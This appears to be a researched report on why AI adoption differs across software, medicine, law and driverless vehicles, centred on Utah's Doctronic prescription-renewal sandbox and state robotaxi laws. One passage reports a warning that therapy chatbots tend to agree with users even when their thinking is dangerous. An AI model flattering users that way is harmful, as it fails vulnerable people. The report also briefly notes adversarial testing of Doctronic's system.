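That number doesn't measure how often AI invents cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and the database includes only those where someone caught the mistake and a judge wrote about it. More use of AI would increase the count even if the models were getting more accurate. Lawyers are also partly at fault, since they can look up a case in a minute or two. It is much harder to notice when a brief cites real cases but misses the best argument.

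### Does licensing explain why software went first?

Programmers adopted AI much faster than doctors and lawyers did. Licensing, which most countries require for doctors and lawyers but not for programmers, explains only part of the difference. A licence limits who may treat a patient or represent a client, but usually leaves the licensed person free to choose tools. No law stops an American doctor from asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, yet only about 12% told the American Medical Association that they did.

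Code is also easier to check. A computer can compile and test a program within minutes, so programmers find many mistakes quickly. AI developers also use such checks in training. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that tasks with easily checked answers give a clear signal for improving the model. AISI reports expert-level performance in mathematics and coding, and weaker results where success is hard to judge. Part of software's lead is therefore technical, because the models are better at it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can grade, which makes AI look more capable than it is in messier work.

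Comparing tasks within software is one way to test these explanations, because licensing does not vary between them. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Seven companies had not gone beyond AI assistants in their regular work, four gave limited tasks to agents, and one used several agents together. Most uses were closely tied to code, where tests and other automatic checks can catch some errors. AI had made less progress in deciding what a product should do or how to structure it, though neither task needs a licence.

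People were still needed even there, because a program can pass every automatic test and still do something its users didn't want. Every company that gave agents limited tasks had a human check the results, and one that worked under safety rules required two people to review code. Two practitioners said that for complex or unusual tasks, they could write the code themselves faster than they could check the AI's.

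The same interviews show that regulation can matter even where no licence is required. One safety-regulated company had built a team of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions, but could not put it into regular use. Safety work requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and the agents did not always behave the same way. This legal barrier has a technical cause, since a more predictable system could meet the requirement.

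A programmer can also undo a mistake easily. Version-control software stores every earlier state of a program, so a team can usually restore the last one that worked. But a doctor can't take back a dose of the wrong drug, and a lawyer who withdraws a brief that cites invented cases may still have to pay a fine. The table compares the three explanations for six kinds of work.

| Work | Licence needed? | Automatic check? | Cheap to undo? | Use of AI |
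|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for a website | No | Largely | Usually | Very common |
| Code built into a machine | No, but safety rules may apply | Partly | Often not | More cautious; one company in the interviews avoids it |
| Advertising text and images | No | No | Before publication | Common |
| Notes of a doctor's visit | Yes | No, but the doctor was there | Before anyone relies on them | Common |
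| Second opinion on a diagnosis | Yes | No | Not always | About 12% of American doctors |
| Court filing | Yes | For citations | Not once filed | Unknown, with over 1,000 decisions about invented material |

How hard a mistake is to undo seems to fit these cases best. Advertising has no automatic check and medical notes come from a licensed profession, but in both someone can correct a bad draft before it does harm. Six examples prove little, however. Legislators also tend to require licences for work in which mistakes are hard to reverse, so the effects of licensing and irreversibility would be hard to separate even with a large data set.

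### What people actually give to AI

Usage records provide a broader test, though they come from the AI companies. In early 2025 Anthropic matched a large sample of conversations with its Claude models to the tasks of different occupations. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37% of the conversations but 3.4% of American jobs. Arts and media came second, with 10% of the conversations and 1.4% of the jobs. Software tests can't judge a poem or a slogan, so automatic checking cannot fully explain heavy use.

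Claude was especially popular with programmers, which exaggerates software's lead. OpenAI's 2025 study of personal ChatGPT accounts found that only 4.2% of messages were about programming. Writing was the most common use at work, and most of those requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. Users who supply the original can easily judge the new version.

In March 2026 Anthropic compared the work people gave to Claude with the work a language model could in theory speed up. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were feasible by this measure, but Claude's use covered only 33%. About two thirds of the feasible work was therefore not being done with Claude, even though this field has the best automatic checks and the fastest adoption. Licensing can't explain the gap, because the field requires no licence.

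The gap between feasible and actual use is probably smaller than it looks. The feasible share is based on 2023 ratings of whether a language model, with suitable software, could at least halve the time a task takes. Nobody had tested the tasks individually, and the results from GDPx and Epoch suggest that some remain beyond today's models. The usage figures also exclude other companies' systems. But they show that removing a licensing requirement would not by itself bring AI into wide use.

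Licensing matters most where AI already does well without help. In Goh and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who had access to it, so requiring a doctor to make the final decision could lower accuracy on cases like the study's. Lawmakers would need evidence from real patients rather than written cases to justify dropping that requirement.

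## Legal exemptions that let AI practise medicine and law

Utah has begun collecting evidence from real patients. Since January 2026, it has let an AI system from the company Doctronic help renew prescriptions, which American law reserves for licensed people.

### Why prescribing and legal advice need a licence

Patients usually cannot tell that a prescription is bad until it has harmed them, so the state checks prescribers' training before licensing them and can revoke their licences later. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that medicine standardized its training to protect patients from "unproven practitioners", and that AI needs a similar licensing system.

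American states treat legal advice in much the same way. Someone without a licence may publish general information about the law but usually may not advise a person on a particular case. Lawyers must keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and they can lose their licence if they don't.

A licence shows that someone is competent and identifies who is responsible for mistakes. Nobody can discipline a program, so someone has to be responsible for what it does.

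### How a sandbox suspends the rule

A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive state rules for a company that submits a safety plan. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft". For 12 months, extendable once by up to a year, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, against Doctronic's prescription renewals, or to punish the doctors named as prescribers on them. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

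Such an exemption tests whether licensing is the only barrier to unsupervised renewals. If it is, they should begin soon after the state suspends the rule. The test is imperfect because the state attaches its own conditions and the company picks a task it expects to do well.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient pays $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors. The process has five steps:

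1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor.
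5. The renewal goes to a pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The original list had 192 medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

Human review decreases in three phases. Doctors check every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of decisions each month. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", so the first figure is 250 in all, although Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives it as 250 requests for each of the nine groups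 of medicines. Doctronic must also show consistent safety before leaving the first phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal cites its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. That study tested diagnosis, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Bressman said the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

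### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers thought 69% of the referrals were justified. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 needed more information, such as a laboratory result |
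| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 referrals were needless |

The reviewers therefore agreed with the AI about 85% of the time overall. When they disagreed, the AI had either made a needless referral, which wastes the patient's time, or approved a renewal that should have waited, which could do harm. The state's AI office called the extra caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Doctronic prefers to cite a figure of 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. At that rate, about 43 of the 65 doubtful renewals in the table would have passed the second review and 22 would not. But reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the approval rate. A fair check would also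 send the second doctor some of the 655 renewals that the first approved, because the first may have missed something in those too.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample behind these percentages small but does not give its size. State data obtained by journalists and summarized by Nonalgorithmic show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. If the AI kept recommending renewal in 72% of cases and doctors kept approving 91% of those, 600 completed renewals would come from about 900 assessed cases. If those cases were spread evenly over the nine months, the five-month sample would contain roughly 500. The other 1,400 requests may have ended before the AI reached a decision, for example because the medicine was not on the list. The AI may also have started recommending renewal less often.

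Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. By the rule of three, 600 renewals without one would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 200. Doctors checked the renewals first, so the record is even weaker evidence of what would happen without their review.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which wants to reduce their role, and they knew what the AI had recommended. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a recent stomach ulcer, the reviewer might see nothing wrong. Agreement between the reviewers and the AI can't show whether the AI asks the right questions or whether its patients stay well. Testing that would require independent doctors to interview some of the patients again without seeing the AI's recommendation, and someone to follow the patients for months.

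The state checked some of this. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, that the disagreements generally involved mild risks, and that an outside evaluation had begun. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that another outside team had tried to trick the system and found possible weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but that judgment doesn't cover patients who lie to get a medicine, whom doctors also have to deal with.

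### The medical board's demand

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on unsuitable treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of a patient on blood thinners who has since developed a stomach ulcer.

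State officials refused the next day, saying that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. That addresses the concern about the first phase, but the board objected mainly to the later phases. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a better argument in a May memo. Critics wanted the AI to see each patient's full medical record, because Surescripts shows only which medicines a patient has collected, not conditions such as kidney failure. The office replied that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information than that. Busy clinics approve them in batches, and a Utah pharmacist may supply up to 30 days of many medicines in an emergency without asking the prescriber. About 22%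 of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider, so requiring a full record could exclude many of the people the service might help most.

But the office conceded that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist often knows the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Full records also matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to offer to retrieve the patient's records or arrange a free video visit, while letting the patient refuse both. It also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the drug list and requiring doctor visits and laboratory tests for people on certain blood thinners. The state has since removed a heart-rhythm drug from the list.

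In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in adult medicine, urged the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot show this, and that doctors who review an AI's recommendations may come to trust them too much. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports licensing medical AI, thinks such resistance comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in the outcome, but the College named the evidence that would change its position, so its objection is largely about how well the AI performs. Its general policy is closer to an objection in principle, since it wants AI to assist doctors' judgement and never replace it.

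### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. An insurance policy is of little use to patients if the company can deny that it owes them anything. Utah's AI office proposed in its May memo that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and drop the damages limit for renewals. The state later listed clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

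Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, had noted in March that courts have yet to decide who is responsible when an AI prescribes badly, mainly because no one has brought such a case. She considers most of the medicines low-risk and worries more about "scope creep", in which officials approve one narrow use and AI soon ends up doing much more. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes another of her concerns: doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up, and even a perfectly accurate renewal system could remove that prompt. The state now lists Mello as an adviser.

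### What the FDA has done

Utah can waive only its own rules. Doctronic treats its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it has become a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbot and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. The agency has indicated that it will mostly not intervene in the field, though a later administration could be stricter. IDx-DR, the retina program, had to satisfy the FDA before it could work without a doctor. Doctronic has not publicly faced such a test, although the drugs on its list include blood thinners.

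### No unsupervised renewals yet

In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but in August a doctor was still approving every one. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the same arrangement in October. So there is no sign that the AI had renewed a prescription on its own by then, a year after the state signed the agreement.

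The exemption therefore removed one barrier but left others. The service mainly still needs proof of safety, so the remaining obstacle is largely technical, although the state enforces it through the review phases. Demand has also been low. Doctronic's founders said that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the service in its first year (Fortune, 2026), but it received 2,317 requests in nine months. Even if each request came from a different person who paid $4, the company would have earned only $9,268. As long as a doctor has to check every renewal, the service probably costs more to run than it brings in.

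### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has since approved more pilots, some with stricter conditions. Legion Health may use AI to renew certain psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. The system must refer the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the system's decisions to have a doctor agreement rate above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% are both below these thresholds.

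In October Utah announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's app can issue new prescriptions, not just renewals. The patient photographs their face, and the AI scores the severity of the acne and picks from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 within about a week, then at least 10% each month. To move to the next phase, the app must agree with the reviewers at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that should have gone straight to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

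August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions from a list of about 148 medicines, as Doctronic does. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's agreement adds outside evaluation, clearer liability terms and better access to medical records, all of which critics had found lacking in the first pilot. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first.

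Nolla also met the medical board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. That should make the results more credible than Doctronic's. None of the newer pilots has published results yet, and the state has about 40 more proposals to consider. Texas and Wyoming have similar exemption programmes, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services permanently.

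### Garfield AI and the legal sandboxes

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield AI as an ordinary law firm, without a legal exemption. Anyone in England may give general legal advice, and the law reserves only a few activities, such as conducting a court case, for authorized people. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim.

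The regulator set separate conditions for competence and responsibility. The system may not suggest case law, because it might invent citations, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the usual insurance. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, himself a lawyer, said he would check every output at first and later only a sample, much as Utah planned for Doctronic. Little public evidence exists on how often Garfield makes mistakes or how much money its clients recover. So far, it mainly shows that an AI service can operate within a licensing system if a licensed person takes responsibility for its work.

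Utah's Supreme Court has also overseen a sandbox for legal services since 2020. The court waived the rules against non-lawyers owning law firms and, for some companies, the rule against non-lawyers giving legal advice. Participants reported tens of thousands of services, with only about one complaint of harm for every several thousand. That rate is encouraging, but clients often can't tell when advice is bad. It is also weak evidence about AI because, as with Doctronic, lifting the rule did not by itself produce an autonomous service. Lawyers stayed central to nearly all the early participants' work, and few companies asked to let software advise people alone.

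DoNotPay offered AI legal services without an exemption, advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused it of never testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000, and the order became final in 2025. The case concerned false advertising, so even a state that abolished legal licensing would not have protected the company.

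### States that restrict AI therapy

Other states have instead restricted AI in mental health care. In June 2025 Nevada barred companies from offering AI that provides mental health care, or from claiming that their AI can provide it, with fines of up to $15,000. In August Illinois prohibited AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for paperwork and, if the patient agrees, to record and transcribe sessions.

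Supporters of these laws mostly cited safety. Earlier that year the American Psychological Association had warned federal regulators that chatbots posing as therapists tend to agree with users, even when a user's thinking is dangerous. A therapist is trained to challenge such thoughts and can call for help. Illinois officials also said the law would protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers. Better chatbots could reduce the safety risk but would increase the threat to those jobs.

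Neither law sets a safety standard that a chatbot could meet to be approved. In a 2025 randomized trial, however, Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms of depression under staff supervision. Both laws restrict products sold as therapy, but people can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer much as a therapy app would.

Utah took a third approach in 2025. It allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising in the conversation and forbids companies to sell the health information users share. A company could therefore sell the same chatbot as a mental health service in Utah but not in Illinois. This legal difference doesn't show which state has judged the risk correctly.

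## The same driverless vehicles under different laws

Driverless cars allow the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In early 2026, Waymo was testing its cars in Manhattan with a person behind the wheel, because New York law requires one. The technology alone can't explain why the cars operate without a driver in one city but not the other.

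That doesn't prove that the law explains the difference. Cities also vary in weather and street layout, and companies start in the cities where they expect to do well. These factors may vary along with the law and could produce the same pattern without it.

### Snow, old streets and easy cities

Steinke (2026), in *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*, asks whether safety findings from places such as Phoenix hold in a Chicago winter. Denver also gets plenty of snow, and the prospect of it has not kept Waymo away. Colorado allows driverless service, and the company has more than 100 cars in Denver, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026). But Waymo opened the service only a few months ago and has not yet carried the public there through a full winter, so Denver provides only a partial answer.

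Street layout may matter more. In GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025), Boston's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, called the city's streets complex, congested and chaotic, and said even safe cars would be unwelcome if they drove like confused tourists. *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026), a survey by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that robotaxis now run in cities with roads that are easier to navigate, so their crash rates could rise when they move to harder ones. The law also influences where companies go, since Waymo has less reason to prepare its cars for Boston if Massachusetts won't let them carry passengers.

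Comparing different rules within one city avoids most of these problems. On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis City Council voted to require a human monitor in every driverless vehicle. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day, calling it a "back-door ban", and the council failed to override him on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. A few votes would have changed what Waymo could do in Minneapolis, even though the cars, streets and weather would have been the same.

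### Who regulates the vehicle, the driver and the street

Traditionally, the US government sets safety standards for vehicles, the states license drivers, and cities regulate the use of roads. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* explains that driverless cars have blurred this division because the driver is now part of the vehicle. Congress has not decided which level of government should regulate that driver. The latest bill to set uniform rules, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, has not advanced since February.

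Federal vehicle standards are not what keeps Waymo out of New York, since most of its cars are modified consumer models that already meet them. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, so it needed an exemption, and on July 31, 2026 it received the first one for a robotaxi.

State law matters most. The industry's trade association counts 26 states that allow vehicles to operate without drivers and 24 that allow only testing or have no law on robotaxis, according to a newspaper report quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Why Waymo is stuck in Big Apple traffic*. Where no law covers robotaxis, companies and officials can disagree about what is allowed. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* reports that New York and Washington, D.C., require a human operator behind the wheel.

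| Place | Driverless passenger service | Latest development |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Florida, Texas | Legal | Texas recently adopted formal rules |
| California | Legal with state permits | Freeway ban on Waymo since November 11, 2026 |
| Colorado | Legal | Lawmakers want new rules on traffic tickets and disabled access |
| Illinois | Not authorized | Legislators were considering a bill in October 2026 |
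| Massachusetts | Illegal | The governor dropped a plan to legalize it in spring 2026 |
| New York | Illegal without a human at the wheel | The governor withdrew her proposal in February 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | Illegal; testing requires a safety driver | A bill failed on November 12, 2026 |

States that allow driverless cars still have to adapt laws that assume a human driver. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. California's new rules let officers send the manufacturer a notice instead, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Colorado legislator Chad Clifford also wants a clear way to ticket the cars in his state, where one drove through a pedestrian-only farmers' market in September while vendors were setting up.

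Cities often have little say. California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo into San Diego over a formal protest from the region's transit agency. The city council could only pass a resolution asking the state for more local control, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). The Illinois bill would bar Chicago from regulating the vehicles. A rule can also favour one company's design. A New Jersey bill would require cameras and at least two other sensors, which would effectively ban Tesla's cars, because they use only cameras, but not Waymo's.

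### New York withdraws its plan

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting companies apply to run driverless services outside New York City. The plan covered only for-hire vehicles and would have expired in 2028, according to Newsday. Hochul said it would make roads safer and help people get around.

She withdrew it on February 19. Her spokesman said that, after talks with legislators and others, "it was clear that the support was not there to advance this proposal". He did not mention a crash rate or any failure of the cars. Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* reports that Waymo said it was disappointed and would take the matter to the legislature.

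Drivers' groups had led the opposition. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, with more than 20,000 members, argued that excluding the city would not protect drivers there, because drivers who lost jobs upstate would come to the city for work. The Independent Drivers Guild gathered over 20,000 signatures for a statewide ban on robotaxis, according to WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026). Some street-safety advocates also objected, and the transit group Open Plans called Waymo's cars incompatible with New York City's streets.

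Companies also had money at stake. Streetsblog Empire State describes the Guild as supported by Uber, which wants laws that require ride services to mix robotaxis with human drivers, so that Waymo doesn't get too far ahead. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports that the two companies together spent more than $15 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026. But $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to insurance law, so the total is a poor measure of how hard anyone lobbied for driverless cars.

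In late 2025 Waymo had also proposed a $20 million fund for displaced workers if the state legalized its service. Vital City divides this by the city's 180,000 licensed drivers and gets a one-time payment of $111 each. That understates what a displaced driver might have received, because most drivers would not have lost their jobs at the start. If 5% had, each of those drivers would have received about $2,200, still far less than a year's income.

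The city's own experiment ended soon afterwards. Waymo's permit to test eight cars, with a person at the wheel, in most of Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn lapsed on March 31. Zipper (2026) writes in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive the pilot. Changing the state law would not be enough to start a service in the city. According to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, companies that test there need state and city permits, and those carrying paying passengers also need a licence from the Taxi and Limousine Commission. The commission has a duty to protect licensed drivers and can cap the number of vehicles.

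### Boston and Washington

Boston has hosted driverless-car tests since 2016, when Motional, a company based there, began testing on the city's public roads. In October 2025 city councillors proposed an ordinance to bar driverless cars until a study had examined their effect on drivers' jobs. Even after the study, the ordinance would have required every car to carry a human who could intervene, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). A Waymo spokesman called the proposal a ban "based entirely on vibes", according to Claims Journal's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

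The state government was more favourable at first. In February 2026 Eric Paley, the Massachusetts economic development secretary, called adopting driverless cars a "moral imperative". He asked whether anyone would withhold a vaccine that kept 80% of people out of the emergency room to protect emergency workers' jobs (Agency Checklists (2026)). He cited Waymo's figures on deaths. There have still been too few deaths for those figures to prove much, but the evidence on injuries would have supported his argument.

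Governor Maura Healey's administration had planned to legalize driverless ride services in an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in the spring after Paley met labour leaders, including representatives of a new union for the state's 70,000 app-based drivers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Other bills were pending in October, when Cambridge, next to Boston, held a hearing. One councillor said streets laid out in the 1600s were already dangerous enough. The city's disability coordinator called the cars a key to independence for people who cannot drive (*Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge*, Boston 25 News, 2026).

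Washington, D.C., came closer to legalizing driverless vehicles. Waymo had driven more than 300,000 test miles there by July 2026, with safety drivers. Councilmember Charles Allen's bill would have allowed limited driverless service by 2028, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. The first version would have charged $6 million for a three-year permit and 15 cents per mile. Before the vote, Allen added bargaining rights for Uber and Lyft drivers, union rights for maintenance workers, and limits of 200 cars per company and 800 in all.

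The bill still failed in committee on a 3–3 vote on November 12. Ibrahim, in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, attributes the defeat mainly to concern about jobs. One opponent, Zachary Parker, also worried that driverless vehicles with up to ten seats would compete with unionized public transport. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George gave a different reason, that the technology was "still in the test phase". Those who voted no said they wanted driverless cars eventually, but also wanted more work on labour rights and on local problems such as motorcades and protests (Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). A successful trial during a motorcade might ease some of the concern about local problems, but it would not address taxi drivers' fear of losing work.

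### Perfect cars or a repealed rule

If Waymo's cars drove perfectly tomorrow, the effect would be very different under New York's human-driver law than under California's freeway ban. The effect of lifting the rule would also differ greatly between the two states.

| Rule | If the cars drove perfectly | If officials lifted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York's human-driver law | The law stays, and the cars threaten more jobs | Waymo would probably apply to start upstate, but would still need the city's approval in New York City |
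| California's freeway ban on Waymo | Waymo could meet the state's condition, and the ban could end | Waymo would still have to fix its problem with work zones |

California will lift its ban once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so the barrier there is mainly technical. CBS News reported that Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, so lifting the ban alone would probably not bring the rides back.

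New York set no such condition, so Waymo has no test to pass. The barrier there is legal, and the opposition that keeps the law in place is largely social, though safety could account for part of that opposition. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* reports an analysis in which Waymo's cars had serious crashes at a higher rate per mile than the city's for-hire fleet. Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark, since robotaxis would replace many of their trips. But Waymo has carried no passengers in New York without a human at the wheel, so its driverless record comes from other cities. The analysis is a reason to run a local trial with published mileage. The withdrawn proposal might have made such a trial possible in upstate cities.

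### Good reasons to refuse, and organized losers

A city can have good reasons to restrict driverless cars even if they are safe. Zipper urges cities like New York, where congestion is a serious concern, not to fall for "robotaxi hype". Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger. At that rate, a robotaxi drives almost two miles for each mile it carries a passenger, compared with about one for someone driving their own car. The increase in traffic is smaller when a robotaxi replaces a human-driven taxi, which also drives some miles empty, and larger when the passenger would otherwise have taken the train.

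Allen wanted to avoid repeating what happened when Uber and Lyft arrived before cities had rules for them. According to MASSterList, robotaxis are unlikely to relieve Boston's traffic but could free land now used for parking. Their effect on public transport is also uncertain. A study cited by Ibrahim found that public transport remained competitive with driverless ride services where it was already good.

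These concerns justify limits on the number of cars, or a tax like Washington's proposed 15 cents a mile, which would discourage driving without passengers. They are a poor argument for requiring a human at the wheel, because a car with a safety driver takes up as much of the street. New York's rule reduces congestion only by making robotaxis too expensive to run in large numbers, and it would do that even upstate on roads with no congestion.

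The economic commentator James Pethokoukis argues in Faster, Please! that organized groups who stand to lose from driverless vehicles are blocking a much wider benefit. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that a small group whose members each have a lot to lose organizes more readily than a large group whose members each gain a little. A taxi driver may lose their livelihood, while a future passenger gains a slightly cheaper or safer ride and is unlikely to attend a hearing. Hochul's office told The New York Times that Waymo's lobbying had not matched the unions' "fierce campaign".

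This explains New York and Massachusetts well. It fits Washington less well, because the unions there won large concessions and the bill still failed. The organized side can also lose, as it did in Minneapolis. Pethokoukis also treats construction zones as a normal problem of expansion, which is hard to accept after Waymo's cars kept entering them despite a recall.

The drivers' loss is real even if the public gains more overall. Those who gain could compensate them, but Waymo's $20 million offer was about 0.125% of the $16 billion it raised in February 2026. A larger offer would be a useful test, because if the unions accepted it, that would show that the dispute was partly about money and that the barrier was more economic than it looks.

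### Driverless trucks

California treated trucks much more strictly than cars. Until April 28, 2026, it banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, while Waymo was already carrying passengers in San Francisco. Truck developers went to Texas instead. Aurora, one of the largest, now runs routes from Fort Worth to El Paso and Phoenix, and between Laredo and Dallas, according to Dnistran's *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*.

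The old rule barred driverless trucks however well they drove, but the new rules set conditions that a good enough truck can meet. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial service. Each phase requires 500,000 miles for a heavy truck and 50,000 for a lighter vehicle, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* adds that a heavy truck's developer must drive 100,000 test miles in California itself. Five trucks each driving 400 miles a day could cover those 100,000 miles in 50 days, so the mileage alone need not delay service beyond 2030.

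Those miles can't prove that the trucks are safe. By the rule of three, 500,000 miles without a death would be consistent with a rate as high as 600 deaths per 100 million miles, about 500 times the rate for all American road traffic. The requirement can expose a bad system, but the other evidence of safety has to come from less serious failures, simulations and the record in other states.

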